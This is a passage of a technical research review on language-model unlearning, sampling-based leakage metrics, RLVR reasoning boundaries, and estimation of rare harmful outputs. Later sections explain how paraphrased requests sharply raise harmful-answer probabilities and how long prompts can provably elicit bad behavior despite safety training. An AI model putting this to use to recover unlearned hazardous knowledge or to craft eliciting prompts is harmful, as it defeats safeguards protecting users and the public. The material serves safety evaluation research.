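where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ the text to forget. As the text's probability goes to zero, the loss goes to minus infinity, so it has no lower bound. Its gradient is that of $\ln \pi(y \mid x)$, which pushes a softmax's logits with nearly constant force however improbable the text has become. Policy gradient, by contrast, slows down as an output becomes rarer.

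A language model uses the same weights for everything else, so this endless push damages it. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget some of TOFU's authors. The model's usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began writing gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. When they trained it to forget 1% of the authors, it came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then moved away. Stopping early would avoid the collapse, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

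### A push that fades

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), is DPO without the chosen answer. With $u$ again for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where the reference model is the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[\ln\bigl(1 + u^{\beta}\bigr)\bigr]$$

This loss can't fall below zero, and it approaches zero only as the forgotten text's probability does. Its optimum is therefore the same kind of zero that DPO has for rejected answers, which a softmax network never reaches. The gradient for each text is gradient ascent's multiplied by

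$$W = \frac{2\pi^{\beta}}{\pi^{\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}} = \frac{2u^{\beta}}{1 + u^{\beta}}$$

The weight $W$ starts at 1. At $\beta = 1$, it is 0.18 when the text's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value and 0.002 when it has fallen to a thousandth. At $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is still 0.67 at a thousandth of the original probability. As $\beta$ approaches 0, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

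To see what this does over time, take a forgotten text that starts with probability 0.01, count everything else as one alternative, and give each its own logit. Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the text's probability by about $2\eta$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Under NPO the step is $2\eta W$, which is about $4\eta u^{\beta}$ once $u^{\beta}$ is small. After $t$ steps, the text's probability is then roughly

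$$0.01 \times (4\eta\beta t)^{-1/\beta}$$

so its logarithm falls only in proportion to $\ln t$. At $\eta = 1$, in exact arithmetic:

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| 1,000 | $10^{-871}$ | $10^{-28}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-868{,}591}$ | $10^{-58}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$ |

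In 32-bit arithmetic, gradient ascent would reduce the forgotten text's probability to zero by underflow after about 50 steps. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights move away from their starting point linearly in training time under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO, assuming that the examples to forget overlap little. NPO keeps the model usable but leaves the forgotten text more probable than gradient ascent does.

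### What a KL term on retained data protects

Developers usually combine a forgetting loss with a term that preserves other abilities. One option is ordinary training on the retain set. Another is a KL penalty averaged over the retain set's prompts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{retain}}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr]$$

In preference tuning, the penalty keeps harmful answers possible because it applies to the same prompts that can draw them out. In unlearning, it applies to retained questions instead, and keeps the model's answers to them close to the original ones. It puts no direct limit on how close a forgotten answer's probability can get to zero, and affects forgotten answers only through the weights they share with retained ones. It also doesn't directly protect abilities that the retain set doesn't exercise.

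Some earlier work also rewarded a large KL divergence from the original model on the forget set's prompts. That objective favors nonsense, since the distribution with the largest KL divergence puts all its probability on the output to which the original model gave the lowest probability. In the TOFU experiments, gradient ascent made this divergence grow very large, while NPO kept it moderate and produced models that gave fluent but incorrect answers.

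The benchmark's main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one, and a value above 0.05 counts as meaningful forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the benchmark's authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while keeping the model useful. Giving the retain set more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that training on the retain set preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. Passing means the test found no clear difference between the two models, which does not prove that they are the same.

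In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) trace collapse to losses that penalize every token of a forgotten text, including common words that are also needed in other text. They conclude that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model.

### Measuring leaks over many samples

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, which can miss answers that remain fairly likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore score the worst of several samples. If each of $k$ independent answers gets a leakage score $S_j$ between 0 and 1, then

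$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Bigr]$$

For scores of only 0 or 1, this is $1 - (1-p)^k$, where $p$ is the chance that one answer leaks. It is the same quantity as pass@k, with leaks as the successes. To estimate it, they draw $n = 200$ answers per question, count the $c$ that leak, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no leak. Each group of $k$ answers behaves like $k$ fresh draws, so it contains no leak with probability $(1-p)^k$. The average over groups has the same expected value, so the estimator is unbiased. With two leaks in 200 answers, it gives a leak@64 of 54%. Inserting the observed rate of 1% into $1-(1-p)^k$ would give 47%, and estimates made this way are too low on average. Drawing a single batch of $k$ answers and taking its maximum is also unbiased but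 noisier. For graded scores, the researchers apply the formula at each threshold and integrate over thresholds from 0 to 1.

An estimate of zero for one question is weak evidence. If none of the 200 answers leaks, the estimated leak@128 is 0, but by the $3/n$ rule $p$ could be as high as 1.5%, which would make the true value about 85%. Averaging over hundreds of questions gives a much more reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

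In one TOFU test, a simple average over samples would have hidden leaks that greedy decoding missed. Under greedy decoding, 19% of questions leaked, and about 20.5% of sampled answers did. These rates are close because two differences nearly canceled. Questions that had looked safe under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of samples on average, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4% of samples.

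### Results on TOFU and MUSE-News

The TOFU experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters and 400 questions about 20 authors to forget. A separate language model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The researchers sampled at temperature 1 without truncation:

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=128$ | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
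| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| GradDiff | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| LoUK | 0.049 | 0.288 | 0.602 | 0.377 |
| PMC | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.149 | 0.235 |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

GradDiff combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, and BLUR-NPO is a version of NPO that sets priorities between forgetting and retaining. PMC trains a model on preferred answers selected from its own outputs. How LoUK compares with the retrained model depends on the number of samples, $k$. LoUK leaks less than a third as often when $k = 1$ but almost as often when $k = 128$.

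Leak@k also has a different meaning under each standard. NPO and GradDiff leak more than the retrained model, so they have forgotten too little. The last four methods leak less than the retrained model at every $k$ in the table, which is good if the answer must never appear but is over-unlearning if the goal is to match retraining.

The retrained model leaks often on some questions and rarely or never on others. If every question leaked in 16.9% of samples, at least one leak in 128 samples would be practically certain, but the measured probability is 0.622.

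On MUSE-News, the score is the share of the correct answer's key words that a response contains, so 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of questions leaked completely:

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=16$ | $k=128$ | Score on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| SimNPO | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
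| BLUR-NPO | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| RULE-NPO | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.20 |

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. On TOFU at top-p 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, leakage hardly grew with $k$ even at temperature 1. At top-p 1, answers leaked even at temperature 0.2.

A leak often depends on a single unlikely token. One MUSE-News question asks the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. In the answers that leaked, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of about 18% after the pound sign. Once it had produced the earlier digits, it gave the correct last digit a probability of 86%. Training had made the start of the answer less likely but left the rest almost intact.

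### Results on hazardous knowledge

WMDP is the benchmark closest to safety training. Its multiple-choice questions are a proxy for knowledge useful in building weapons. Reisizadeh and colleagues used the biology questions to compare NPO with representation misdirection (RMU), which pushes the network's internal vectors for hazardous text in a random direction.

RMU's accuracy rose with $k$ when sampling was random enough. This rise is hard to interpret, because a model guessing at random among four options would pick the right one at least once in eight tries 90% of the time. Free-form answers are better evidence. A judge model found almost no leakage from RMU at temperature 0.2 and top-p 0.2, but clear leakage that grew with $k$ when both were 1.

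NPO reached zero observed leakage by damaging the model's ability to answer. The NPO model's accuracy stayed at 26% for every $k$ and every sampling setting, and the judge found no leakage in its free-form answers, but those answers were largely gibberish. When the researchers added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the NPO model chose it 94% of the time, compared with 12% for the original model and 62.5% for RMU.

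### RULE: training on the model's own leaks

Ordinary unlearning lowers the probability of one wording of each answer and may leave paraphrases likely. Reisizadeh and colleagues address this with RULE (Robust Unlearning under Leak@k), which starts from an unlearned model and repeats these steps:

1. Sample several answers to each question in the forget set, and some to the retain set's questions.
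2. Score the answers and add those that leak to the forget set. A similar filter adds answers to the retain set.
3. Run the unlearning loss again on the enlarged sets.

On TOFU, they drew 20 answers per forgotten question in each of three rounds, and the whole process took about two hours. Leak@128 fell to 0.041, with the best score on retained questions.

That is close to zero but still rising with more samples, from 0.019 at 32 samples to 0.029 at 64 and 0.041 at 128. RULE can only learn from leaks that it samples. If a paraphrase appears in 1% of answers, 20 samples include it 18% of the time, and even 60 samples would include it less than half the time.

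The TOFU test was also unusually favorable to RULE. The researchers trained it on the test questions and used the same automatic score to select the leaks and to measure the result. On MUSE-News, they generated separate training questions from the articles, and leak@128 was still 0.68. The benchmarks differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that much of RULE's success on TOFU is specific to the questions it was trained on.

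The researchers summarize how leakage grows by fitting the curve $1 - (1 - L_1)k^{-\gamma}$, where $L_1$ is leak@1. For any positive $\gamma$, the curve approaches 1 as $k$ grows. For RULE on TOFU, $\gamma$ is 0.006, and the curve gives about 0.03 at 128 samples, below the measured 0.041.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

Scholten and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that unlearning tests should examine a model's whole distribution of answers. Their method gives upper limits on leakage that hold with a chosen confidence $1-\alpha$. When each answer either leaks or doesn't, the method uses the exact binomial limit, which extends the $3/n$ rule to samples that contain some leaks. With five leaks in 1,024 samples, the 95% upper limit on the leak probability is about 1%.

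For graded scores, they bound the probability that an answer leaks more than some amount $x$. The limit is the observed share of such answers plus

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

This margin covers every $x$ at once but is much wider than the yes-or-no limit. With 1,024 samples and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.8 percentage points even if no answer leaks, compared with 0.3% for the yes-or-no limit. Reducing the margin to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 1.5 million samples.

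They applied the yes-or-no limit to a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the knowledge was gone, but sampling produced correct answers, and the upper limit on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of questions. The true rate may be lower than the limit, but the correct answers prove that it isn't zero.

Their remedy adds a term to NPO that reduces the entropy of the model's answers to forgotten questions, so that sampling stays close to the greedy answer. They also set the temperature to zero when the model is confident. Both changes help only if the greedy answer is safe. In their tests, the remedy substantially reduced leakage, measured by word overlap with the correct answer. Reisizadeh and colleagues later found no benefit on TOFU, where NPO had a leak@128 of 0.764 with the entropy term and 0.745 without it. They criticize word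 overlap because an answer can name the wrong genre and still score 0.8 by repeating the rest of the correct sentence.

### Developments in 2026

Divergence Decoding avoids fine-tuning the large model. Merchant and Levy train two small models, one with the forget set and one without it, and use the difference between their logits to adjust the large model's logits during sampling. If $P$ is the large model's distribution, $q$ is that of the small model without the forget set and $p$ that of the small model with it, the adjusted distribution is proportional to

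$$P(v)\left(\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

for each token $v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. All the factors are positive, so every token stays possible. A second version sets the logits of the $k$ tokens with the largest difference to minus infinity. This gives exact zeros, but only in the sampler.

The exact zeros caused a problem when Merchant and Levy compared the result with retraining. If the sampler deletes any token in a forgotten text, the loss on that text becomes infinite, whereas a retrained softmax model would give a finite loss. For this comparison, they therefore replaced minus infinity with a finite logit.

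They also trained the large model to imitate the version without zeros, so it could run alone. On TOFU, this model matched the retrained one on leak@k. If the goal is to match retraining, that is better than RULE's near-zero score, but it means the model still sometimes gives the forgotten answers.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the *Leak@k* researchers, proves that a model's internal vectors can still encode a secret even when its output reveals nothing about it. This can happen when moving an internal vector in some direction adds the same amount to every logit, because the softmax cancels such a change. Zero leakage here means that the output doesn't depend on the secret. The secret text can still have positive probability, as any lucky guess does.

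They then trained new output layers to read answers from the internal vectors. In one MUSE-News example, the NPO model gave the year of a party as 2004, but an output layer attached to an intermediate layer gave the correct year, 2005. Their method PARS, which trains against such output layers, made this knowledge harder to recover but reduced sampled leaks only modestly. On MUSE-News, PARS had a leak@64 of 80.6%, compared with 90.9% for NPO and 83.3% for the next-best method.

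For reasoning models, *STaR* (2026) proposes a score based on the worst leakage across plausible decoding strategies, so a model can't pass just by doing well under greedy decoding. Leakage also depends on the question asked. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails to state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent of his country. It also notes that light further training can partly restore forgotten knowledge.

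## Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning: telling rare from impossible

Unlearned models can still leak rare, unwanted answers. Researchers who train models to reason have a similar problem with correct answers, because one that doesn't appear in thousands of samples may be impossible or only rare. Much of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones.

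### Accessible questions and empirical support

*The Invisible Leash?*, which Wu and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in October 2026, compares models before and after such training, question by question. Let $s(x)$ be the probability that one sampled answer to question $x$ passes the check. At a resolution $\epsilon$, the accessible questions are

$$A_\epsilon = \{x : s(x) > \epsilon\}$$

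With $\epsilon = 0$ and no truncation, a softmax model can access every question that has a correct answer of allowed length, both before and after training. Detecting any change in which questions it can access requires a positive $\epsilon$.

A test can't measure $s(x)$ directly, so Wu and colleagues use empirical support, the set of questions for which at least one of $n$ sampled answers passes. If $s(x)$ is one in 10,000, a question has a 56% chance of being in this set with 8,192 samples and a 2.5% chance with 256. Membership therefore depends on the number of samples and partly on luck.

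Each question then has one of four outcomes:

- Kept: both the original and the trained model solve it at least once.
- Gained: only the trained model does.
- Lost: only the original model does.
- Never seen: neither does.

### More questions lost than gained

Wu and colleagues compared eight trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the models they started from, on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and logic puzzles. For most models, they sampled 4,096 or 8,192 answers to each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 to most others. For some puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked problems, they sampled up to 16,384.

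| Trained model | Kept | Gained | Lost | Never seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

If training had changed nothing, chance would produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had an unusually long training run, shows 175 losses and 48 gains, a gap far too large to be chance. The differences for Phi4 and OLMo could be chance.

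The counts also depend on how many questions the starting model could solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2 failed on 175 (6.8%) of the 2,563 questions its starting model had solved, and solved 48 (5.7%) of the 841 it hadn't. The rates are much closer than the counts, though the unsolved questions were presumably harder.

The Reasoning Gym results show how the number of samples can reverse a comparison:

| Task | Original, 1 sample | ProRL, 1 sample | Larger number of samples | Original | ProRL |
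|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

A score that stays flat as samples increase doesn't prove that the model can't solve the remaining questions. On family relationships, ProRL's score was 86% at every sample size from 2 to 512, then rose to 88% at 1,024, so correct answers to at least one question were rare, not impossible. The same could be true of leg counting, where ProRL's score reached 30% with two samples and stayed there through 1,024, while the original model's score kept rising.

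Some of the original model's successes may be lucky guesses, because many of the checks cover only the final answer. Answers in AIME, one of the mathematics contests in the study, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would be right at least once in 8,192 tries 99.97% of the time. If training makes a model guess less, it could stop getting such questions right without losing any real ability.

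### Lost answers are still possible

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted reasoning written by two stronger models. On the AIME 2024 questions that ProRL no longer solved, the perplexity of Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning rose from 1.70 under the original model to 2.12 under ProRL. That change would make a 1,000-token text about $10^{96}$ times less likely. But a single token with probability zero would have made the perplexity infinite, so ProRL could still produce this reasoning.

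Some of the lost answers may have had exactly zero probability under the sampler, because the tests used temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Suppose a solution depends on choosing the less likely of two tokens, and the sampler applies the temperature before top-p. If the network gives that token a probability of 20%, the temperature lowers it to 9% and top-p keeps it. If training reduces the 20% to 10%, the temperature lowers it to 2.5% and top-p removes it. The cutoff is a network probability of about 15%. Below that, the token can't be sampled at these settings, however many samples are drawn, unless truncation is turned off.

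The KL-penalized optimum doesn't predict any losses. If correct answers have reward 1 and wrong ones reward 0, and the reference model is right with probability $c$, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1 - c + c\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

This factor is never below 1, so the chance of solving a question can't fall, however many samples are drawn. At $\beta = 0.1$, it raises a success rate of one in a million to one in 46. Training can therefore make a previously unseen answer appear in samples without adding anything to the model's support.

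The losses must come from the ways real training departs from this optimum. A correct answer that training never samples earns no reward, and updates on other answers can make it rarer because they change the same weights. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to training that settles on the wrong kind of solution after too few samples. The training method also matters. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with two methods, fine-tuning on worked solutions kept or raised coverage on all six mathematics benchmarks, while the reinforcement learning method DAPO lowered it on four.

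ProRL uses a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference model. If each reset makes the current policy the new reference, the effects of successive rounds compound. Two full rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ would lead to the same optimum as one round at $\beta = 0.05$. In the running example, the second round would lower the harmful probability from $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ to $2.1 \times 10^{-11}$.

These measurements all concern correct answers, but the difference between an output that is missing from samples and one that is impossible also matters for safety. Harmful answers could disappear from a test after training and still be possible, and answers that no test had found could become common if the reward favored them by mistake. The counts don't carry over to harmful answers, because safety training penalizes those, whereas the answers lost here were ones the reward favored.

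### Evidence that training widens what models can solve

Some studies find that reinforcement learning does more than make familiar answers reliable. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that ProRL's developers reported lasting gains on some difficult programming tasks and on tasks unlike those in training, but plateaus on others.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed questions that the original model had failed to solve in 256 samples and found that some became solvable during training. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gain. A model with a 0.2% chance of solving a question on each attempt fails all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and without any training it would still have a 40% chance of solving that question in another 256 samples.

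A more convincing experiment in the same paper restricted updates to questions where all eight of the model's attempts had failed. This raised the share of questions solved within 256 samples above the original model's on both benchmarks tested. Updates on questions the model already solved more often could lower this share. The updates on failed questions had no correct attempts to reinforce, so they probably worked by making wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for answers the model hadn't tried.

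A smaller study supports the opposite view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%, so most of these answers were not very rare even before training. The paper still found a modest gain in reasoning from longer training.

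*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning whose scores were statistically indistinguishable from zero early in training and clearly positive by the end. The paper treats them as new abilities, but their early scores, like success rates, may have been too small to detect rather than exactly zero.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. It finds that training on hard problems can help a model solve new ones but makes it forget how to solve easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains in subjects where the model has already had a lot of training, but the model forgets less in unfamiliar subjects, so the gains show there. This is consistent with the counts from Wu and colleagues, in which every comparison had both gains and losses.

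### When a tiny probability matters

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that safe deployment depends on how often a rare failure happens, not on whether it can happen. If a billion people run AI agents that could delete a company's database, one failure in a billion runs may be too many.

If the rate stays fixed, though, a low enough probability is practically the same as zero. In the running example with $\beta = 0.01$, the harmful probability is $3.8 \times 10^{-46}$. A service that had answered a billion such prompts a day since the Big Bang would expect about $2 \times 10^{-24}$ harmful answers in total.

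But the rate doesn't stay fixed when the prompt changes. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safety training. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, they estimated these probabilities of a harmful answer:

| Model | Original wording | Riskiest of 25 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ | 0.0015 |
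| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.0014 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 0.14 |

The paraphrase made a harmful answer from Phi-4 about 300 million times as likely. Estimates as low as $10^{-12}$ are rough because they come from about 1,000 reweighted samples, and the zero for Qwen can't be exact because a softmax network never assigns a probability of exactly zero. The high rates are more reliable. When the researchers sampled directly from the riskiest paraphrases, harmful answers appeared after fewer samples.

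### Estimating rates too small to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the general problem, called low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a given distribution of inputs, when ordinary sampling would almost never find a case.

They tested this on transformers with one, two and four layers. The models always output their top-ranked token, so the randomness came from the inputs. For each of eight input distributions, they chose 256 tokens with true probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They measured these probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ has about a 1 in 15,000 chance of appearing in that many ordinary runs.

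One group of methods used importance sampling to draw more inputs that make the rare token likely. The other group fitted a distribution to the network's activations and extrapolated into its tail. One of these methods split each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It could then pair every first part with every second part, turning $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones.

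Importance sampling generally gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find examples of the rare output. If it finds none, its estimate is zero even though the true probability is above zero.

The loss they used to score estimates treats such a zero as infinitely wrong. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

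$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low gives 6.7, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

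They also propose an estimator that divides a rare event into stages. If each of nine stages has a one-in-ten chance given the one before, the whole event has probability $10^{-9}$, but a modest number of samples can measure each stage. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier extrapolation method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the earlier method could do better because it tends to overestimate.

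Yang and colleagues study rare outputs from a fixed prompt, which is closer to the question of whether a harmful answer is possible. Like Angell and colleagues, they reweight samples from an altered model, but they create it by adjusting the original model's parameters until the rare event becomes common. If 10% of the altered model's samples contain the event and each of those has an importance weight of $10^{-8}$, the estimated probability is $10^{-9}$. The difficulty is making every version of the event more likely, not just the easiest to find.

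They tested the method on over 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. For events with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-7}$ that depended on certain tokens appearing, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting training. On GPT-2, each estimate needed only 128 samples after training. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability on average. They chose events whose true rates could be checked independently, so harmful behavior by an agent remains a harder test.

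A developer also needs to know the risk across many prompts, which Jones and colleagues forecast. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability of harmful output that only one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Their method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are positive constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in a test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a harmful probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ then shrinks the logarithm by a third. The forecast is 0.2% for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for one in 100,000.

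In tests of the single riskiest prompt, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the prompts. The forecasts rely on deployment prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts, so they don't cover users who invent new kinds of prompt.

### Can some prompt always bring a behavior back?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions, a prompt can make a rare behavior likely however rare it was. They treat the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight $w$ and a well-behaved one with weight $1-w$. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 for very bad to 1 for very good. The theorem makes three assumptions:

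- The weight $w$ is above zero.
- The bad component stays bad after every prompt, with an average score of at most some negative number $\gamma$.
- The two components remain distinguishable. After any number of sentences from the bad component, the KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence is on average more than some $d > 0$.

Then for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \delta$. The theorem guarantees such a prompt with a length, in sentences, of

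$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\ln\frac{1}{w} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \ln 4\right)$$

This is because, by Bayes' rule, a prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by the ratio of the probabilities that the two components assign to the prompt. Text typical of the bad component raises these odds by a factor of about $e^d$ per sentence, so a short prompt can offset even a tiny $w$. If a component with the running example's harmful probability of $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ met the assumptions, with $d = 5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula would give a prompt length of 4.1 sentences. Lowering the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut the probability to $3.8 \times 10^{-46}$ but raise the length only to 22 sentences. At $w = 0$ the length is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee.

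Wolf and colleagues also conjecture that RLHF may make bad behavior both rarer and easier to trigger. In their experiments, the estimated $d$ was about five times as large for a fine-tuned model as for its pretrained version. With $\delta = 0.01$, a fivefold increase in $d$ would outweigh a fall in $w$ from 1% to one in ten billion.

The theorem doesn't prove that every behavior with positive probability can be triggered, though people sometimes summarize it that way. Suppose a model writes a harmful sentence with probability one in a million at every step, whatever came before. Harmful text is then possible, but no prompt makes it more likely. This model has no component that meets the theorem's assumptions, because a component that kept producing harmful sentences would soon give long harmful texts more probability than the whole model does. A softmax gives every text positive probability,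 but this doesn't guarantee that the network contains a persistently harmful component.

Whether real models contain a badly behaved component is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract components from a model, so they used a version of Llama 2 13B chat fine-tuned towards bad behavior as a stand-in. The ordinary chat model's behavior shifted within a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicts. This supports the mechanism for the behaviors they tested, such as agreeableness, but doesn't show that the theory's assumptions hold for every harmful behavior.

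The theorem also concerns only the next sentence, rather than a long answer, and assumes that every sentence has a correct score. It proves that a prompt exists, but an attacker may not be able to find it, and a limit on prompt length could exclude it. But the formula gives an upper bound on the length needed, so shorter prompts may work.

The result can still hold when safety measures are added around the model. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, a fixed safety instruction lengthens the guaranteed prompt roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. Choosing the best of $n$ answers adds only $(\ln n)/d$ sentences to that prompt, or 1.4 for 1,000 answers at $d = 5$, because a prompt can make all the answers bad. The result doesn't apply to GUARD's kind of rejection if the check detects every harmful answer, because the sampler never has to return an answer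 that fails.
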